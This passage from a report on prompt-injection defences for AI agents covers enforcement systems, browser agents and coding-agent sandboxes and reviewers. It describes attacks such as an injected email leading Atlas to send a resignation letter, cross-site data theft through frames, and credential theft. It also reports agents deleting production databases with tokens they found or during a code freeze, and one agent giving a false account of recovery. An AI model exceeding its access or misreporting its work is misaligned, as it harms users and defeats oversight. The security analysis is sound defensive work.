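With only 100 malicious tasks, the difference between 22% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but the larger fall from 17% to 4% probably isn't. With enforcement, the agent also failed about five or six more of the 50 harmless tasks. An AI judge found clear overcaution, such as refusing a legitimate request, in only 6% of the harmless tasks, so the guard probably disrupted others in less obvious ways.

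The value of enforcement also depends on the model. Without a defence, only 7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. AIRGuard reduced this to 1%, but useful completion fell from 90% to 72%. That trade makes sense for payments but is hard to justify for an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

AIRGuard is less strict than CaMeL. It estimates how risky some actions are, and these estimates can be wrong. On a second benchmark, most of the attacks that got past it with two GPT models succeeded because it did not recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

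### Attackers who know the rules

CaMeL and FIDES did well against fixed attacks, but such attacks also made earlier defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model need testing against attackers who adapt as well, and they ran a small test of this kind on one of these defences.

Progent checks every tool call against a list of permissions. On three parts of AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task because Progent uses a language model to write and update its permissions.

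The result is encouraging but weak, because Narisetty and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only one style of adaptive attack, which may have been a poor one. There is still good reason to expect these defences to resist attacks better than filters do. Nothing an attacker writes can change a fixed rule, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits or a part of the system that still relies on a model. Nobody has yet shown how often a determined attacker can do that.

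### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every attack of a defined kind, including those that tests don't try. But security is hard to define for agents that disclose information on purpose. The classical standard, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data, so a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would violate it.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposed comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same plan and the same checks on tool calls, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if any two possible values of the private data that an attacker can tell apart using an injection can also be told apart using some input to the reference agent.

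Suppose the calendar assistant sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak by this definition, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send one. The definition doesn't count the user's availability as leaked, since the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a *fence*, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure, however the attacker words the injection. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked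 the theorem, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

The examples show how a control can look sensible and still fail. If an agent already holds private data from an earlier session, it could leak that data as soon as it reads a stranger's message, so withdrawing the email tool after that but before it opens a secret file is too late. Asking the user to approve "the next email" is also unsafe, because an injected email can use the approval before the intended one does. Approving the exact content of the email prevents that leak, although an attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

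The proof doesn't show that an agent is useful, because a control that blocks everything is also relatively secure. It doesn't cover systems of several agents, or damage that leaks nothing, such as deleted files. It also excludes most of the agents people use today, because their models choose every tool call as they go and so have no fixed plan to give the reference agent.

### Who uses these designs

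The clearest case of deployment is Microsoft's May 2026 release of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), says that most agents in production still rely on a warning in their instructions or a hand-made list of permitted actions. The toolkit makes FIDES available, but developers still have to label their data and choose policies. There is no clear public evidence that any commercial product runs CaMeL itself.

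One obstacle is the work these systems require. Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, though they can put Progent in front of an existing one. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust and keep those decisions up to date. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then stop the agent from working.

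Running costs are another obstacle. Wang and colleagues found that defences of this type could cost up to three times as much as an unprotected agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes reusing plans for common requests and replacing some model calls with ordinary software. These changes reduced token use and delay by up to half in internal tests. Reusing plans helps most when requests are repetitive.

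Better models should make these designs more practical. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness less with more capable models, and FIDES also reduced it less with o1. But newer models resist injections better even without outside enforcement, which gives product teams an excuse to put off adding it.

These designs suit the invoice agent described earlier. Its steps rarely change, the company already has a list of approved vendors to use as a policy, and one fraudulent payment would cost far more than the extra tokens. An assistant that must handle whatever an employee asks is much harder to protect this way, because nobody can write all of its policies in advance.

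## Browsers that act for their users: Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

A browser agent is a general-purpose assistant that reads pages, clicks and types in a browser where the user may be logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. Anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits can try to inject instructions, and if the agent follows them, the attacker may reach all of those accounts.

### How an agent breaks the separation between websites

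Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy, where an *origin* is roughly one website. If a user has a bank's page open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the rule prevents the malicious page from reading or changing the bank's page. The rule also applies if the malicious page displays the bank's page in an embedded window called a frame. Li and colleagues point out that a person usually moves information between sites, and browser security relies on that person to judge the risk. Browser agents now move much of this information instead.

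Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested what seven browsers with AI features let their agents read. In the attack they studied, a malicious page contains a prompt injection and displays a sensitive site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both and enters the private content into a form that goes to the attacker. This attack is limited to sensitive sites that allow other sites to frame them, but it also works in reverse, with a malicious advertisement stealing content from the page around it.

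The researchers carried out the whole theft on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the access that such a theft needs, though the researchers did not demonstrate a successful injection against them. Brave, Edge and Firefox had more limited agents and stronger security. Where agents have this access, the same-origin policy is no longer a deterministic control, because its strength depends on how reliably the model resists injection.

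### Chrome's critic and its limits on websites

Google's main addition to Chrome is a second model that checks the agent's actions without reading the web. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads the page and proposes each action. Google trains this model on known attacks and uses Spotlighting, but still regards it as inherently vulnerable. Before Chrome carries out an action, the second model, a Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't manipulate it directly. If the critic vetoes the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

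Google says CaMeL partly inspired this design, but the critic gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL does. Chrome's planner, unlike CaMeL's, chooses each step after reading the page, and the critic is a model that can misjudge the step. If the user asks for a T-shirt, the critic should detect an attempt to open the user's webmail. It is much less likely to detect that a fake review has steered the agent to a dishonest seller, because adding a T-shirt to the cart matches the user's request.

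Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content sorts the relevant origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites. A fixed check lets the agent open a URL written by the model only if the URL is already known and public. This is meant to prevent data leaks through the URL, a risk that OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also covers.

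Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent was allowed to both read and act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing about two months later, still found the conditions for a cross-site theft in Chrome. Even the full design can't separate content written by different people on the same site. A webmail inbox is a single origin that holds both private mail and messages from strangers, and the agent can also send mail from it. Limits on origins would do little against an email with injected instructions that make the agent reply with private information.

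User confirmation covers some of this gap. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical sites. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", since Chrome first has to recognise the action as consequential. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker's wording is safer to plan around because Chrome uses models for some of these checks.

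While the planner works, a classifier checks every page for injections, and Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags. To test the agent, Google automatically generates malicious sites, starting from attacks written by researchers. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, through advertisements or social media posts, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as stealing credentials. Outside researchers can earn up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's security boundaries.

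Companies can add their own limits. Berschadski says Chrome Enterprise Premium applies a company's rules on sensitive data to the agent as well as the employee, and that the agent can't open or export anything the employee can't. As with EchoLeak, the second limit doesn't protect data the employee is allowed to see.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI launched Atlas for macOS in October 2025, with its agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business users. Google mostly describes defenses in the software around the model, while OpenAI has written more about training the model itself.

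OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and test it again, several times, before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for successful injections. The attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users.

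According to OpenAI, the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that human testers missed. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, and in December 2025 it released one to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. The process should find many weaknesses before criminals do. But OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. A newer attacker may also succeed where an older one failed, as Gray Swan's did against Claude Opus 5.

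### What each protective setting removes

OpenAI also lets users limit what the agent can reach. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a logged-out mode and a Watch Mode for sensitive sites. In February 2026, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT and "Elevated Risk" labels to certain features.

| Setting | What it removes | Who it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The agent's access to the user's accounts | Anyone whose task needs only public pages | A malicious page can distort the result |
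| Watch Mode | Nothing, but it keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing | People who use the agent on sensitive sites | The user may miss a harmful step |
| Lockdown Mode | Live browsing, agent mode, deep research, images from the web, file downloads by ChatGPT and network access for code written in Canvas | People and organisations with sensitive data, such as executives and security teams | A cached page or uploaded file can mislead the model, and permitted apps can leak data |
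| "Elevated Risk" label | Nothing, but it explains the danger | Anyone deciding whether to turn on a feature | The user may accept the risk without understanding it |

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for any task that doesn't need the user's accounts. He considered logged-in use most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison worried that Stuckey's talk of defence in depth would create a false sense of security, because some attackers would still get through.

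Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving rather than to recognise attacks. Browsing, for example, uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company disables some features when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees about data. Agent mode is one of them, so a user who wants this protection has to give up the browser agent. This suggests that OpenAI can offer only limited assurance for the agent.

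Lockdown Mode began with enterprise, education and healthcare plans and became available to personal accounts starting in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists its gaps. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. In employer-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow.

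OpenAI advises those administrators to avoid untrusted apps and not to let trusted apps write anything where an attacker might see it. For example, a comment in a shared document can leak company data if an outsider can read the document. Read-only access is less risky, but it may supply data that an attacker then steals by another route.

Perplexity's submission to NIST, by Li and colleagues, puts more weight on fixed rules. It recommends that every agent have at least one runtime constraint, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on the number of payments. It also suggests letting users set a risk level above which the agent must ask for approval, and summarizing the agent's other actions periodically, since people who see too many requests may approve them without reading. These recommendations are for agents in general, and the record of Perplexity's own browser, Comet, is less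 reassuring.

### Reported flaws and measured results

Fortune (2025) reported in December that, in the week Atlas launched, a user showed that a web page could get Atlas's agent to replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. It also reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed a flaw in Comet, and that Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to indirect injection.

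LayerX, a security company, provides the broadest public comparison of vendors' responses. According to SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials*, LayerX built a web page with a puzzle game in which wrong actions counted as correct. Six browser agents accepted this premise and could then be led to ignore their safety rules and steal credentials. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists when LayerX reported the flaw to each company and how the company responded.

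| Product | Date of report | Outcome when LayerX published |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without a fix |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX published its findings in July 2026, after the companies had had five to nine months to respond. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* concluded that most of the browsers tested might still be vulnerable. LayerX did not test Chrome's own agent, so the result does not show whether Google's critic would have stopped the theft.

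OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on the grounds that they lacked a complete prompt injection attack, even though they describe their theft from Atlas as a full proof of concept. Google, Microsoft and Brave were more receptive and sent thoughtful replies. A company that waits for a complete attack can avoid spending time on theoretical problems, but it may also leave an agent with far too much access until somebody finds wording that makes the attack work.

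Neither Parker nor OpenAI's account of Atlas gives an attack success rate. Anthropic publishes one for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension. In internal tests that combined techniques known to work, fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with the extension's safeguards. An attacker who adapts might do better, and an injection in a popular advertisement would reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and each had a 0.08% chance of obeying, about eight would obey.

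A success rate also does not measure how much an agent can do once an injection succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it has unusually strong powers and can run its own code inside web pages. An agent that rarely follows an injection may still be a poor choice for someone whose browser is logged in to a company's payroll.

### What replaced Atlas

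OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* presents this as a move to more capable tools in ChatGPT and Codex, and does not cite security as the reason. Users now have three main ways to give OpenAI's agent a browser, and the security risks differ between them.

The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its cookies and logins separate from the user's Chrome profile. An injection can therefore reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to within the app's browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks by default before using each new website, and users can keep lists of allowed and blocked sites. Since September, websites have been able to offer tools to ChatGPT in this browser. Each tool works only on the page that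 provides it, and users can turn the feature off.

Codex's Chrome extension works in the user's logged-in sessions. Chrome lets it read and change data on every website, and Codex's own settings restrict what it does. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says that Codex asks before using each new site unless the user turns on an option, labelled "Elevated Risk", that allows all sites. Codex also asks each time it wants access to the browsing history, and users can't grant that access permanently. But approving a site doesn't make everything on it trustworthy. For example, a user who approves Gmail also exposes the agent to emails from strangers.

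The third option, a cloud browser, runs on OpenAI's computers. When it launched in July, it worked only on public pages and, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, could not sign in to websites or make payments. From 25 August it could sign in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the user types the password into a form the model can't see, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The session is also separate from the user's own computer and the open tabs and saved passwords on it.

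Hiding the password prevents an agent hijacked by prompt injection from stealing it, but the agent can still act in the account because the login persists on OpenAI's computer. By November, OpenAI's release notes described agents buying things with a saved card. The July limits would have contained an injection regardless of how the model behaved. OpenAI relaxed the most important one within about seven weeks, presumably because a browser that can't log in isn't much use for everyday errands.

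Chrome's agent, now called auto browse, still relies on the critic, the site limits and human approval. Chrome's browsing history now marks the background pages the agent visited, which should help anyone reconstructing what went wrong.

### Manage the risk or block the browser

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre largely agree that prompt injection will persist. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering. Two weeks earlier, David C wrote for the Centre that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

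They draw different conclusions from this. OpenAI expects faster discovery of attacks, better training and other safeguards to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. It hopes people will eventually trust its agent as they would a colleague who knows about security. David C puts limiting the damage first, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. David C also favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A browser agent reading a stranger's page would then have no more access to the user's bank than the stranger has.

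Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, gave the strictest advice. In December 2025 it wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include injection, stolen credentials, wrong purchases, default settings that put convenience before security, and employees who might have the agent complete their cybersecurity training. Better resistance to injection would not prevent wrong purchases that result from the agent's own mistakes.

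Google takes nearly the opposite view. Berschadski calls the browser one of the easiest and safest places for employees and agents to work together, because it already enforces the company's access rules. This is a fair argument against agents that employees install without telling anyone, but a weaker one for letting any agent into sensitive accounts, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection has the employee's access and passes the same checks.

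Banning particular browsers has also become less practical. A company could block Atlas by name, but the same abilities now exist in the ChatGPT app and in Chrome, which many companies depend on. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* makes this point while promoting the company's own secure browser. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, but Chrome is indeed much harder to block. Palo Alto Networks also found a flaw that let an extension hijack Chrome's Gemini side panel.

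A better rule for most employers is to restrict which accounts an agent can enter, whichever browser it uses. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* also advises limiting agents to the accounts and pages each task needs. Employees can reasonably use a logged-out agent to compare suppliers or check flights, because the worst likely result is a bad recommendation that someone can check. Employers should keep agents out of payroll, banking and executives' email until developers can show what an agent hijacked by prompt injection would be unable to do there.

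## Coding agents: approval prompts, sandboxes and reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex

A browser agent can reach whatever its user is logged in to, but a coding agent can often reach more because it works through a command line. There it can change files, run programs, download software and contact other machines using the developer's keys. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both relied at first on asking the developer to approve risky actions. Developers approved nearly everything, so both companies now let them leave most of these decisions to an operating-system sandbox and a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions.

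### One bug fix, step by step

In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a parser, a program that interprets structured text, in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. It may not put code into production, the live system that customers use. The fix might also need a package, which is software written by someone else.

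The table shows which control acts at each step, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit the parser | Asks the developer | Goes ahead inside the project folder | Goes ahead inside the workspace |
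| Run the tests | Asks the developer | Reviewer model decides | Goes ahead in the sandbox, with no network |
| Install a package | Asks the developer | Reviewer decides; its rules permit packages the project already lists | Needs approval, because the download uses the network |
| Send the change to the shared repository | Asks the developer | Reviewer decides; its rules permit the session's own branch but not the main one | Needs approval, for the same reason |

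A file in the repository might tell the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. If the agent obeys and the controls in the table fail, the repository can still reject the package, and the agent has no authority to merge its own change. OpenAI also has an AI model review every pull request made inside the company. OpenAI tuned this model to raise fewer false alarms, even though it then misses slightly more faults, because people bypass a defence that is slow or too often wrong.

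### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the developer a command and waits for a yes or no. Developers can see so many prompts that they stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is weak evidence that they pay more attention to plans, since a developer may reject a plan because they want something different.

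In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a reviewer model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of auto mode's 937, so an inattentive person adds almost nothing to the reviewer model. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own production systems would probably be more careful. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

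Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### What the operating system enforces

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts by setting in advance what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, says the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

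Claude Code sandboxes commands using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, so the operating system enforces the limits. Commands can read and write in the project folder but cannot change files elsewhere. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones.

The limits also apply to every program that a command starts. This matters for the bug fix because a test suite or a package's installation script can run a lot of code that doesn't appear in the command. Someone approving the installation can't tell from the prompt what the script will do, but the operating system still restricts it.

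Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox runs on a remote server, and the developer's real repository credentials stay outside it. When Claude sends a change, a proxy checks that it is going to the permitted branch before attaching the real credential.

Codex blocks network access by default and usually confines local commands to the current workspace. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a slightly looser policy for the company's staff. The policy allows expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

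Anthropic's claim that sandboxing leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong. If the list of allowed network destinations includes a public code-sharing site, the agent can publish private code there. Unlike CaMeL's policies, a sandbox doesn't track where data came from. The agent can also damage files inside the project or write code that does harm once someone merges it.

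Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation.

### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. In both, a separate model decides whether the agent may take a proposed action. The table draws on Anthropic's account, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and the test results in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

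| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes outside the project | Requests that would otherwise wait for a person, mostly to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
| After an objection | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way | The same, or the agent stops and asks the user |
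| After repeated objections | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases of overreach; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach; 0.7% of synthetic injections |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |

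These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only some kinds of injection. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. Their 0.9% is also an imperfect estimate of the false positive rate, because some users may have approved requests that should have been refused.

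Like the weapons filter, auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a second reasons about whatever the first flags. The second check cuts the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

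Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewer should read. Anthropic withholds tool results because they may contain injected instructions, and the agent's own messages because they might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A separate probe checks tool results for injections and warns the agent if it finds any. Without the tool results, the reviewer may be unable to check who owns a job that the agent cancels by number. OpenAI's reviewer can read the earlier result that names the owner and can occasionally run its own checks, but it is also exposed to hostile text in those results.

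Auto mode also checks tasks that the main agent hands to a helper. The helper's instructions look as if they came from the user, and Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion in their chain of CaMeL agents. Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

Claude Code and Codex also put the reviewer in different places. In Codex, it examines only the actions that the sandbox doesn't contain. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

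Developers can use Claude Code's auto mode with or without a sandbox. Without one, any command that the reviewer wrongly approves runs with the developer's full access. Codex runs routine commands in a sandbox, which confines them even if nobody would have recognised them as dangerous. But if its reviewer wrongly approves an exception, that action bypasses the sandbox.

### How the reviewers did in outside tests

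Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never been given.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. The reviewer contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against the same models without it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attempts succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or reviewer, and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not the hardest test for either product.

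Both reviewers did much worse when the task was unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 routine operations tasks with no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves.

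| Share of actions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original requests | 54% (13 of 24) | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Permitted actions blocked, original requests | 37% | 10% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% |
| Permitted actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% |

With the original requests, neither reviewer blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Using a stronger model did not reduce the forbidden actions that Codex's reviewer missed. It reduced Claude Code's misses only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

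The tasks leave the scope vague on purpose, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary work. Across the three products tested (the third was Alibaba's Qwen Code), 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. The developer would often know the missing rule, such as which files are theirs, so a person can catch this kind of danger but a reviewer model can't. The 1,053 testers, by contrast, faced a command whose danger was visible in its text.

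Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify the environment, owner and component that the request covered. The reviewers improved, as the table shows, and the agents improved even more. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The researchers made sure the added sentences were complete and correct, but a busy developer would not always do so.

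Codex's reviewer still made some errors of judgement despite clear rules. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A sandbox with no route to the production database blocks every attempt to reach the database, including attempts that look sensible.

### Databases deleted without an attacker

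In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who was building software on the coding platform Replit, reported that its agent had deleted an entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing enforced it. The setup lacked a separate production database that the development agent couldn't reach. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically after the incident, and The Stack quotes Masad as saying that the company also had backups. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually. After an accident, people shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what they can recover.

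In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

To do this, it needed access to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane saying that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. One request deleted the production database and, as far as Crane could see, its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

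Three limits were missing or incomplete:

- **Narrow access.** The token covered the whole Railway account. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but its set-up process didn't make the difference obvious.
- **Deletion protection.** Railway's website held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. The interface that the agent used deleted them at once.
- **Separate backups.** Crane said that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

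Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps other copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and that the request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway now delays all deletions, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours.

The delay is the most dependable of these fixes because it works regardless of who sends the request or why. A sandbox on Crane's computer could also have blocked the request, but only if it didn't allow connections to Railway, which developers who host their software there may well need. A reviewer model might have blocked the use of a token from an unrelated file. Auto mode's default rules instruct its reviewer to block agents that search for credentials.

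Anthropic's engineers have logged incidents in which one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another tried to change the structure of a production database. In a later case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode's reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, but Claude had enough access to do the damage.

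### How developers loosen the limits

Developers often remove controls that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. According to the company, 5% had rules allowing any command, and another 43% had rules allowing, for example, any Python program. The second kind is hardly safer, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts.

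Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

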